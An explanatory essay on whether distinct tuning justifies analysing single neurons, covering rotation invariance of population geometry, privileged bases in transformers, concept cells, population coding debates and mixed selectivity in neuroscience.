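# Whether distinct tuning justifies analysing single neurons in brains and artificial networks

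## Tuning curves, population geometry and what a rotation changes

Single-unit analysis means studying a brain or an artificial neural network one neuron at a time. A researcher presents a range of stimuli, measures how strongly one neuron responds to each, and tries to infer from the pattern what that neuron contributes. Much of what neuroscientists know about vision and movement came from this method, and researchers who study the inner workings of language models also use it. The objection in both fields is that two populations of neurons can hold the same information, arranged in the same way and equally easy to use, while no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. It is then unclear why the particular neurons a researcher measures should matter.

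In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) proved that the objection fails under one condition. Roughly, if an optimally efficient population has no negative activity and its neurons' response patterns differ enough, then every other optimal population contains the same neurons. Both the objection and the theorem concern an operation called rotation.

### Units, tuning curves and populations

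A unit is one neuron of a brain or one coordinate of a layer in an artificial network. Its tuning curve is its response as a function of the stimulus or another task variable. Real neurons are noisy, so the curve shows the mean response over many presentations. The classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in the primary visual cortex of cats. Many neurons there fire most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge tilts away, which gives a bell-shaped curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that even a sharply tuned neuron leaves some ambiguity. It fires equally for edges tilted clockwise and anticlockwise of its preferred orientation by the same small angle, so other neurons are needed to distinguish the two.

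The population response vector lists the responses of all units to one stimulus. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) uses one entry per recorded neuron, giving its firing rate averaged over trials. If three neurons fire at 5, 0 and 12 spikes per second, the vector is (5, 0, 12), a point in a space with three axes. These axes, one for each actual unit, are the native axes. As the stimulus changes smoothly, the point traces a path or surface that neuroscientists call a neural manifold.

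Two stimuli can be compared by taking the dot product of their response vectors, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For (5, 0, 12) and (4, 3, 0) the dot product is 20, all of it from the first neuron, the only one that responds to both stimuli. The representational similarity matrix, Q, contains the dot products for every pair of stimuli. Each diagonal entry is a stimulus's dot product with itself, which is the total squared activity it evokes. Q also determines every angle and distance between response vectors, since the squared distance between the responses to stimuli i and j is Q<sub>ii</sub> + Q<sub>jj</sub> − 2Q<sub>ij</sub>. In this literature, "geometry" means these angles and distances.

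### Layers, ReLU and the residual stream

The units in an artificial network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common such function in small networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −3, and no constant, the sum is −1 and the unit's output is 0. A linear readout is the same weighted sum without the nonlinear step.

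Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have two kinds of coordinate that are easily confused when both are called "neurons". An MLP neuron is a hidden unit in the feed-forward block (the "multilayer perceptron") of each layer, taken after a nonlinear function has acted on every unit separately. The second kind is a coordinate of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, the vector with which the model first represents a word or word fragment. Layers take their input from the stream through one linear map and add their result back through another, with no unit-by-unit nonlinearity in the stream itself. The feed-forward block is also wider, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

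### A 45-degree turn

Suppose two units are recorded during three stimuli, consisting of a tone, a flash, and the two together. Unit 1 responds to the tone and unit 2 to the flash, so the population vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A 45-degree rotation about the origin moves each point (x, y) to (0.71(x − y), 0.71(x + y)), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
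|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Flash | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

After the turn the three vectors are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41).

Each row of the table holds population vectors and each column holds a tuning curve. The rotation leaves the dot products between population vectors unchanged. Tone with flash gave 0 before and gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 after, tone with both gives 1 before and after, and the squared lengths remain 1, 1 and 2. The tuning curves do change. Before the rotation, unit 1 responded to the tone with or without the flash. Afterwards, its response rises for the tone, falls for the flash and stays at zero for the pair. Unit 2 changes from a flash detector to a unit that responds to all three stimuli.

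A later stage of processing need not lose any information. If it used to detect the tone with weights (1, 0), it can switch to (0.71, 0.71) and get the same outputs for the three stimuli, 1, 0 and 1. The sum of squared weights is unchanged and total squared activity stays at 4, so a penalty on squared activity and squared weights is the same for both codes. Other penalties differ between them. For example, the sum of absolute activity rises from 4 to 4.24. This is consistent with *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026), which notes that every common penalty except the squared one breaks the symmetry. The rotated code also contains a negative response, which is impossible for a firing rate, and in the theorem it is the non-negativity of activity that prevents rotation.

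Every rotation leaves Q unchanged. If the population vectors are the columns of a matrix Z, then Q = ZᵀZ. A rotation multiplies Z by an orthogonal matrix O, for which OᵀO is the identity, so (OZ)ᵀ(OZ) = ZᵀOᵀOZ = ZᵀZ. (Mirror reflections satisfy the same equation, and "rotation" includes them here unless stated otherwise.) Conversely, two populations of the same size with the same Q are always related by an orthogonal matrix. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) relies on this classical result.

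In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a working language model, a 200-million-parameter transformer with a 1,280-dimensional stream. They first gave the model a normalisation step that treats all axes alike. They then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that takes input from the stream, and its inverse into every matrix that adds to the stream. The model's prediction error barely changed. Training had nonetheless made some of the original axes carry far larger values than randomly chosen axes would.

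MLP neurons do not allow the same freedom, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and would set the −0.71 in the example to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The paper adds that these axes may still not line up with interpretable features.

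### Why the geometry does not fix the tuning

According to Kriegeskorte and Wei, tuning curves determine the response vectors and therefore all the distances between them, but the same distances are compatible with many sets of tuning curves, each set a linear mixture of the others. They describe a tuning curve as a projection of the whole cloud of response points onto one axis, and many different sets of axes span the same cloud. The geometry does not show how the information is spread over units. A few selective neurons might carry a distinction between two stimuli, or all the neurons might carry a little of it.

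A rotation sometimes leaves the tuning curves looking much the same. If two units respond to a direction θ with cos θ and sin θ, turning the response space by 30 degrees gives cos(θ + 30°) and sin(θ + 30°), the same two waves with their preferred directions shifted. But shifting every unit's preference is not always a rotation, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show. They consider four ReLU units with preferred directions 90 degrees apart, and four test stimuli spaced the same way. When preferences and stimuli coincide, each stimulus drives one unit, and all the off-diagonal entries of Q are zero. When the preferences shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus drives two units at 0.71, so neighbouring stimuli share a unit and have a dot product of 0.5. A linear readout with suitably adjusted weights recovers the direction perfectly in both cases, so a different Q does not necessarily mean a different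 function.

Two assumptions limit how far Kriegeskorte and Wei's argument applies to recordings. The first is that noise is equally large in every direction of the response space, or that the responses have been transformed to make it so. If a neuron's variability grows with its firing rate, rotating only the mean responses can change how well a downstream observer tells stimuli apart, and Kriegeskorte and Wei consider the best way to treat such noise unresolved. The second is that geometry is defined by distances, which don't change under shifts or rotations. Adding 0.71 to unit 1's response to every stimulus in the rotated tone-and-flash code removes its negative response and preserves every distance, but it changes the dot product of tone and flash from 0 to 0.5 and raises the total squared activity from 4 to 5.5. The theorem uses dot products because Q reflects that difference.

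### Reordering units

Swapping the two original units gives (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). This also leaves Q unchanged, but it preserves the tuning curves too, so there is still a tone unit and a flash unit, with their labels exchanged. A reordering is an orthogonal matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and two units have only two possible orders but a continuous range of rotations.

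Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, measure this contrast. The usual ways of comparing networks look for the best match after any rotation, so they cannot detect whether individual tunings agree. For networks of equal size, their alternative allows only reordering the neurons. Without the preliminary centring and scaling that they recommend, the mismatch between the tone-and-flash code and its rotated version is 0 if rotations are allowed and about 1.53 if only reorderings are. The second mismatch is large, since the whole response table has a size of 2 on the same scale.

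The order of neurons is not wholly arbitrary in a brain. Whittington and Dorrell note that long connections take up space and use energy, which favours placing similarly tuned neurons together. This affects a neuron's position but does not settle the shape of its tuning curve. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) reports that, in a test on a 32-unit hidden layer, reordering and rotation left the geometry unchanged to numerical precision. By contrast, rescaling each unit by its own factor between 0.5 and 2, with compensating output weights, preserved the network's outputs but changed a measure of how winding its training path was by 2.4% on average.

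### Four meanings of "meaningful"

The claim that single units are meaningful may mean that no other tunings would be optimal, which is the sense Dorrell and colleagues address. In this sense, the claim depends on a stated objective, such as encoding certain variables with as little activity and synaptic weight as possible, and on the population being at the optimum. It doesn't require a unit's tuning to have a simple description.

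Experiments can more directly test whether similar units recur in separately trained networks, or in a network and a brain. Uniqueness would produce recurrence if both systems had reached the optimum of the same problem, but recurrence can have other causes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, suggest that the training algorithm Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, may be one source of recurring axes in the residual stream.

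De Varda and colleagues distinguish recurrence from content, the claim that a unit matches a feature people can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number. A match alone is weak evidence, because among thousands of units some will correlate with almost any feature, and so will some directions that cut across units. They therefore compare the native axes with random rotations of them, and call an axis privileged when it matches a feature better than the rotated axes do. A privileged axis may still respond to several unrelated features.

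Finally, researchers test a unit's causal effect by silencing it and observing what the system can no longer do. A unit with no connection to the output can have a clear tuning curve but no influence on behaviour. Finding an effect also doesn't show that the native axes are special. Silencing unit 1 in the original tone-and-flash code removes the response to the tone and makes the pair look like a flash alone. In the turned code, silencing unit 1 makes the tone and flash indistinguishable. Since both interventions do damage, an experimenter who wants to know whether the native axes matter more than others also has to silence directions that run across several units and compare the losses.

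## The dispute over whether single neurons or populations carry the code

Neuroscientists were arguing about single neurons and populations long before anyone stated the problem in terms of rotation, and their arguments usually combined two questions. The factual question is how selectively neurons respond and how many are active at a time. The explanatory question is whether an account of behaviour should mention individual neurons and their connections, or only the activity of the group. Someone can accept every recording of a highly selective neuron and still think that the activity of the group is what explains behaviour.

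### Receptive fields and grandmother cells

Hubel and Wiesel's work on the cat gave the single-neuron view its method and its first mechanism. A visual neuron's receptive field is the patch of the retina where light affects its firing, together with the pattern of light that affects it most. The neurons that carry signals from the eye to the cortex respond to small spots. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a cortical neuron tuned to edges adds up inputs from several of these neurons, whose receptive fields lie in a row. An edge along the row drives all of them, while an edge across it drives only one or two. If they were right, the wiring explains the cortical neuron's tuning, and a researcher can study both one neuron at a time.

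Some other cortical neurons respond to an edge of the right orientation anywhere within a larger patch, and others respond only if the edge ends in the right place. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) describes how both selectivity and tolerance of position grow along this sequence. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended the sequence in 1967 and predicted single neurons for faces, hands, places and emotional expressions. Hubel and Wiesel had been more careful, warning at the end of a 1965 paper that the three visual areas they had studied went "only a short way" toward explaining how animals perceive everyday shapes.

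The phrase "grandmother cell" comes from a comic story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. A surgeon removes all of the some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, and the patient can no longer think of her. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. The cells in the story are interchangeable, so losing one or two of the thousands would do no harm. Gross and his colleagues soon reported neurons in monkeys that preferred hands or faces, but most of the face cells also fired, more weakly, for many different faces. Gross therefore suggests that a specialised group of such cells represents any particular face.

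### Barlow's five dogmas

The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave the single-neuron view its best-known statement in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), as five propositions that he called "speculative dogmas":

1. To understand nervous function one has to look at interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on how those interactions are organised.
2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons.
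3. Experience and development match each sensory neuron's trigger feature, the pattern it responds to best, to redundant patterns in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word names.
5. Rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

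Only the first of Barlow's five dogmas is about explanation. The other four are about how nervous systems work, and they could be true in the visual cortex but false elsewhere. The second resembles the efficiency objective in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem, except that Barlow measured efficiency by the number of active neurons.

Barlow also stated the first dogma more strongly, claiming that a description of how each cell responds to and influences other cells is "complete enough" for functional understanding. David Marr, who founded much of the computational study of vision, replied in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but he thought the description omitted the computational theory, which explains what problem the system solves and why. His objection applies equally to single-neuron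 and population descriptions, since neither tuning curves nor population vectors specify that problem.

Barlow did not believe in grandmother cells either. According to Gross, Barlow thought that one cell could not capture the many dimensions of a percept and proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead. The name plays on William James's "pontifical cell", a single cell to which all consciousness attaches, because there are more cardinals than popes. Barlow's fourth dogma therefore already describes a population code in which few cells are active, and much of the later argument is about how few.

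### Concept cells

The most famous evidence for the fourth dogma came 33 years later. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Later that day, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had made any recorded cell respond.

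They recorded 993 signals, but only 343 came from single neurons. The other 650 were "multi-units", mixtures of nearby cells that the analysis could not separate. To count as a response, firing had to exceed the average baseline by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes. By that standard, 132 of the 993 signals responded to at least one picture, each to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures. One neuron in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was nearly silent for most of the other pictures. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name, which shares no obvious visual feature with the photographs.

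The researchers also tested whether each cell responded to a particular person, and not just to a few pictures that happened to drive it. They measured how well the cell's firing separated one person's pictures from all the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and repeated this for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. In 51 of the 132 cases, the real set scored higher than all 99 random sets, with a median score of 0.94. Thirty of the 51 were single neurons.

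Later work uses the name "concept cell", sometimes with a stricter definition. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), a cell qualified only if it responded to exactly one picture and to the matching written name. Of 314 selective cells, 86 qualified, including 31 in the hippocampus and 40 in the amygdala. Such cells exist, so any population theory has to account for them.

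### Reading a movement from many neurons

In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found broadly tuned neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Each neuron fired fastest for one direction but also changed its firing for most others, roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction. No single neuron specified the reach precisely, although the monkeys reached precisely. The researchers drew an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction, made its length proportional to the neuron's change in firing, and added up the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction in which the arm moved.

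Suppose four neurons prefer reaches at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each fires at 10 spikes per second plus 10 times the cosine of the angle between the reach and its preferred direction. For a reach at 30 degrees, the rates are 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5, which differ from the baseline of 10 by 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. If each neuron is represented by an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by its change in rate, the arrows sum to 17.3 horizontally and 10 vertically. This gives an angle of 30 degrees, even though no neuron prefers that direction. Without the fourth neuron, the vertical part falls to 5 and the sum points to 16 degrees, unless the readout doubles the second neuron's weight.

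The population vector is still made from tuning curves, because a researcher has to measure each neuron's preferred direction before calculating it. The method therefore shows that many neurons are needed, but not that their individual tunings are uninformative. In more recent population work, researchers look for patterns that no set of separately measured tuning curves would reveal.

Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, point to four areas where recording many neurons together has been useful: correlated variability, decoding, neural dynamics and artificial neural networks. Correlated variability is the tendency of neurons to fluctuate together from one trial to the next. For example, a stimulus might make one neuron fire 2 more spikes and another 2 fewer, while a shared fluctuation raises or lowers both counts by 5. Each neuron alone is unreliable,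 but subtracting one count from the other cancels the fluctuation and leaves a difference of 4. Recording the two neurons on different days would not reveal this. Saxena and Cunningham conclude that populations are the "essential unit of computation" in "many brain regions", though not in all.

Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, describe a population doctrine that is "drawing level" with the single-neuron doctrine. They say its greatest impact so far has been on the study of movement. For example, motor cortex is active while a monkey prepares a reach, yet the arm stays still. If the command to a muscle depends on neuron 1's firing minus neuron 2's, 10 extra spikes from each leave the command unchanged. Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2014 that much of the preparatory activity in monkeys cancels in this way. Neither neuron's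 tuning curve would explain why the arm doesn't move, because the explanation depends on the two neurons' firing rising together and on how the muscle combines their signals.

*Barlow versus Hebb* (Eichenbaum, 2018) extends the argument to perception and memory. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the brain works with cell assemblies, groups of neurons whose connections to each other strengthen as they fire together. Eichenbaum favours assemblies over feature detectors because neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, prefrontal cortex and hippocampus often have mixed selectivity and because their tuning changes with the animal's task.

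The hippocampus is also where Quian Quiroga and colleagues found more than half of their invariant cells. The two sets of results conflict less directly than this suggests, because the tasks were so different. The patients only had to press a key to indicate whether each picture contained a face, whereas Eichenbaum relies on complex tasks with changing demands. Brain region also matters. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, contrast the graded tuning common in the neocortex with the mostly invariant responses they found in the medial temporal lobe, and suggest that a full memory needs both. Much of the factual dispute comes from people generalising from the region and task they know best.

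### What the experimenter did not show

Experimenters can only detect a neuron's preference for something they present. The patients tested in 2005 could recognise many thousands of things, but saw only about 89 pictures in a typical session. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Another cell, described in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. The Aniston cell may respond to a network of associated people, or "Jennifer Aniston" may be a wrong description that happened to fit best with the pictures shown.

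The same problem affects cells that appear to respond to nothing. According to the 2026 sleep study, any of the cells that did not respond might have qualified as a concept cell if the researchers had shown its preferred concept. Any count of concept cells therefore depends on the pictures shown.

Monkey face cells are a clearer example. Le Chang and Doris Tsao generated faces that varied systematically along many dimensions and reported in 2017 that a typical face cell responds to a face's position along one axis. Two faces that look nothing alike can drive the cell equally if they share that position. A researcher with only a few photographs could easily mistake such a cell for a detector of whichever face lay furthest along the axis. Quian Quiroga wrote that the result might end the long dispute about grandmother cells in the visual cortex. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected, in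 *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, that almost nobody apart from himself and a few other "oddballs" had been strongly defending them. His objection concerns the history of the debate. The result still shows that small stimulus sets can mislead, which Chang and Tsao found by measuring single neurons more thoroughly.

Kriegeskorte and Wei add that a neuron's tuning shifts with surrounding stimuli, recent stimuli, attention and learning. They still regard tuning curves as a useful first-order description, but warn against treating the curve as the mechanism. None of this is a reason to prefer populations, because the representational similarity matrix has one row for each stimulus and so also depends on the choice of stimuli. With 20 stimuli, the response vectors can differ along at most 19 dimensions, even if responses to a larger set would vary along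 more.

### Whether the brain uses what the experimenter can read

Romain Brette argued in 2019 that neuroscientists mislead themselves when they describe neurons as encoding things. For example, a visual neuron might fire 12 spikes per second both for a faint vertical edge and for a bright edge tilted by 20 degrees. An experimenter who keeps the brightness fixed can plot a neat orientation curve and say that the neuron encodes orientation. But the rest of the brain receives only the spikes, which don't determine the orientation unless the brightness is also known. Brette argued more broadly that spikes are events that cause other events, in a system that constantly acts on its own inputs, and that a correlation between spikes and a stimulus shows what an outside observer could infer.

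Other neurons can remove some of the ambiguity. If two neurons prefer different orientations but brightness multiplies both of their responses by the same factor, the ratio of their rates depends only on orientation. This resolves the example but not the wider point, because it only shows that an observer with more information could infer orientation better. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied to Brette that breaking a complicated causal system into parts and asking what each contributes is a legitimate way to model it. They are right that a coding claim can be a first step in causal analysis, but it has to lead to a causal test, and many published tuning curves are never followed by one.

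The population vector has the same weakness. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2000 that if motor cortex simply activated muscles, the behaviour of muscles and limbs would still produce many of the reported correlations with direction and speed. The vector would therefore point in the direction of movement even if the brain never computed it.

Stimulation experiments come closer to showing that the brain uses a neuron's tuning. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed weak currents into the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction of motion. Monkeys judging which way a field of dots was moving then tended to choose the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. Tuning measured one neuron at a time therefore predicted the effect of the stimulation, though the current reached a cluster of neurons. Arthur Houweling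 and Michael Brecht trained rats to report electrical stimulation of the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and found in 2008 that the rats could sometimes report the stimulation of a single neuron. This small effect shows that one cortical neuron can affect behaviour, but not that rats normally rely on single neurons.

Strong responses are also an unreliable guide to a neuron's importance. In rodent experiments that NYU Langone reported in 2019, cells that were among the least active during a task may have been the most important for doing it correctly. If that holds widely, it counts against Barlow's fifth dogma and against discarding quiet cells before analysis, whichever school the researcher belongs to.

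### How many cells a percept needs

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons devoted to single people, and gave three reasons. Some cells responded to more than one person or object. The pictures covered a tiny part of what the patients might recognise. The researchers had also found pictures that made cells respond within a short session, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to only one thing.

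Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A screening with 94 pictures would then include the right one for about 1 cell in 106, or roughly 9 of the 993 recorded signals. The researchers found 132 responsive signals. Some excess over 9 is expected, because the researchers chose some of the pictures after asking patients about their interests, and because a multi-unit signal combines several cells, any of which might respond. Even so, it seems more likely that a typical responsive cell would respond to many things if the patient were shown them.

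If each cell responds to several things, several cells have to fire to identify which thing is present. Researchers who study concept cells accept this. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes each concept as represented by a cell assembly like those in Hebb's theory, but with unusually selective members. A picture and a name activate different members, which then activate the rest. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces how the grandmother cell failed as a theory and then returned to popular science through the Aniston and Berry recordings. Barwich objects that the mere possibility of such cells is weak evidence that they exist.

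### Axes that the analyst chooses

Population analysts usually summarise a recording by picking a few directions in the response space and plotting activity along them. The most common method, principal component analysis, picks the directions in which activity varies most, but these may not be the directions that matter to the animal. The method can also create patterns that the data lack. Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that it produces wave-like components from data that are smooth in time but contain no oscillation.

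Looking for a direction that separates two groups of stimuli has a different risk. With 100 neurons and 20 stimuli, and barring coincidences among the responses, there is a direction that separates the stimuli for every one of the 524,287 ways of splitting them into two groups. Most of those splits are meaningless. The analyst has to test the direction on new stimuli, because fresh trials with the same 20 will produce similar responses and won't expose the problem. An "axis for animals" that works only for the animals used to find it is no better established than a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" tested on 87 pictures.

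Some population directions do pass a causal test. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor with the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. They first identified the limited set of directions along which that activity normally varied, then changed the rule that turned activity into cursor movement. They reported in 2014 that the monkeys could learn a new rule within hours if it relied on the usual directions, but had much more difficulty if it required patterns outside them. The usual directions therefore reflected a real constraint on the animals. However, the result does not determine which of the possible rotated axes within that set to use.

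One advantage of single neurons is that researchers don't have to choose them, since each neuron's spikes travel down its own axon however the data are analysed. But the receiving neuron adds up thousands of inputs with different weights, and those weights define a direction in the space of its input neurons' activity. In the simplest model, the receiving neuron's tuning curve is the upstream activity measured along that direction, with a threshold applied. A population axis at one stage therefore corresponds to a single neuron at the next. Physically real axes of both kinds exist, but it is hard to show that a proposed axis is one of them.

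### Which level explains behaviour

David Barack, a philosopher and neuroscientist, and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, set out the disagreement about explanation in 2021. They called one side Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington's work on reflex circuits, and the other Hopfieldian, after John Hopfield's networks, which store memories as stable patterns of activity. They argue that the sides disagree about which things come first in an explanation. For example, a window breaks because a ball hits it hard. The molecules of the glass explain why the window was brittle, so they come second. Barack and Krakauer reject the idea that one side believes in neurons and the other in populations, since nobody ever thought a single retinal cell could capture a scene.

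Sherringtonians explain behaviour primarily through particular cells and their connections. On their account, a monkey judges the direction of moving dots because neurons in the middle temporal area signal motion, neurons in a parietal area add up those signals over time, and a decision follows when the total reaches a threshold. Hopfieldians explain the same judgement as a path through a space of possible population states, and cells matter only because they make that space possible. Barack and Krakauer side with the Hopfieldians, partly because the path looks the same whichever neurons the researcher samples. They also argue that any circuit of connected neurons can be described as moving through a state space, but not every such movement has a neuron-by-neuron description that explains it.

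The second reason is weaker than it looks. If every circuit moves through some state space, saying that a circuit does so doesn't distinguish it from any other. The explanation depends on the particular shape of the path, which itself needs explaining, and single neurons may help explain it. The Transmitter's *Population coding* describes work by Liset de la Prida, who found that specific types of hippocampal neuron control the properties of neural manifolds. A Hopfieldian can treat this as a fact about what underlies the manifolds, and therefore as secondary. But a researcher who wants to know why two animals behave differently might trace the difference to one type of cell, and would then have no reason to treat that cell type as secondary.

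Barack and Krakauer also want a stricter use of the word "representation", reserving it for activity that is about something, can be mistaken, and can occur when the thing itself is absent. This standard is not settled. Favela and Machery surveyed researchers on what they mean by the term, and discussed it with Krakauer on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025). An edge detector that fires only when an edge is in front of the eye would not meet Barack and Krakauer's standard. Concept cells come closer. Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues reported in 2008 that cells which had responded to particular film clips fired again when patients recalled those clips, shortly before the patients mentioned them. This single-neuron activity in the absence of the stimulus counts against the view that only populations can have this property.

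Researchers are still trying to reconcile the two views. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, brought together Barack, Krakauer, Whittington and others. Whittington and Dorrell have since defended single-neuron analysis, arguing that biological constraints can make tuning indicate which algorithm is in use. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem combines elements of both views, because it starts from an objective for the whole population, as a Hopfieldian would, but reaches a conclusion about individual tuning curves.

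## Mixed selectivity and whether recorded neurons fall into distinct types

Eichenbaum's case for cell assemblies relied partly on mixed selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several task variables at once. Mixed neurons are hard to reconcile with Barlow's fourth dogma, because no single word names what they respond to. Polysemantic units in artificial networks, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, raise a similar difficulty. Neuroscientists disagree about how common mixing is, and about whether neurons come in a few recognisable types or each neuron combines the variables in its own way.

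### Linear and nonlinear mixing

A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several, and their effects add up. For example, if changing a black circle to a red one adds 4 spikes per second, changing a black square to a red one also adds 4. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on another, so red might add 4 spikes per second for circles and none for squares.

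The difference matters in an exclusive-or task, where an animal must turn right if it has seen exactly one of two cues and left if it has seen both or neither.

| Cues shown | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Turn right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Units A and B have pure selectivity. A linear readout that gives them weights a and b produces 0, a, b and a + b for the four rows. The task requires a and b to lie above some threshold and 0 and a + b to lie below it, which is impossible because both pairs have the same sum. Adding a linearly mixed unit, such as one that responds with 2A + 3B, doesn't help, since the readout could already form that sum.

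Unit C responds only when both cues are present, which makes it nonlinearly mixed. A single ReLU unit can compute C by adding A and B and subtracting 1. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the three units, the readout produces 0, 1, 1 and 0, which solves the task. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four rows. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from units A and B alone, and all 16 when unit C is added. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that, in general, nonlinear mixing spreads the responses over more dimensions, so linear readouts can make more distinctions.

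Unit C is also the most selective unit in the table, since it responds in only one of the four conditions. A neuron can therefore be highly selective and still have nonlinear mixed selectivity.

### Dimensionality and mistakes

In a 2013 paper, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in turn and had to remember them and their order. In one version of the task they judged whether a later sequence matched, and in the other they picked out the two pictures in the right order. Four possible first pictures, three remaining second pictures and two versions of the task made 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons.

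There are 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear readout could make, and used that number to measure dimensionality because it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the responses occupy. Neurons with pure or linear mixed selectivity could fill at most 8 dimensions in this task: one for the baseline, one for the version of the task and three for each of the two pictures. The recorded responses came close to the maximum of 24, which means that many neurons must have mixed the variables nonlinearly. When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, although a decoder could still identify the pictures from the neurons' activity.

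*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports a similar result in mice doing a real exclusive-or task. Each mouse saw one cue and later a second, and only their combination determined which turn would bring a reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, neurons carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. Error trials were scattered among correct trials and took about as long, which suggests that the mice were still engaged and that inattention doesn't explain both the errors and the weaker signal. Neither experiment directly altered the mixed selectivity, so the evidence that animals need it remains correlational.

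However, high dimensionality makes it harder to generalise to new combinations of cues. If an animal learns to detect the first cue using only units A and B while the second cue is absent, the same readout still works when the second cue is present. If every combination of cues evoked an unrelated pattern, the animal would have to relearn the readout for each one.

### How to test for types

Neurons with mixed selectivity can still fall into distinct types. The title of Kaufman and colleagues' paper distinguishes categorical mixed selectivity, in which groups of neurons share the same mixture, from category-free mixed selectivity, in which the mixtures vary without forming groups.

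To test for groups, researchers give each neuron a tuning vector, which lists how strongly each variable affects its firing. If red adds 4 spikes per second and square adds 3, the vector is (4, 3). Neurons of the same type have vectors that point in nearly the same direction. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) introduced a nearest-neighbour test based on this fact. It measures the angle between each neuron's vector and those of its closest neighbours, then compares the typical angle with that expected from random scatter.

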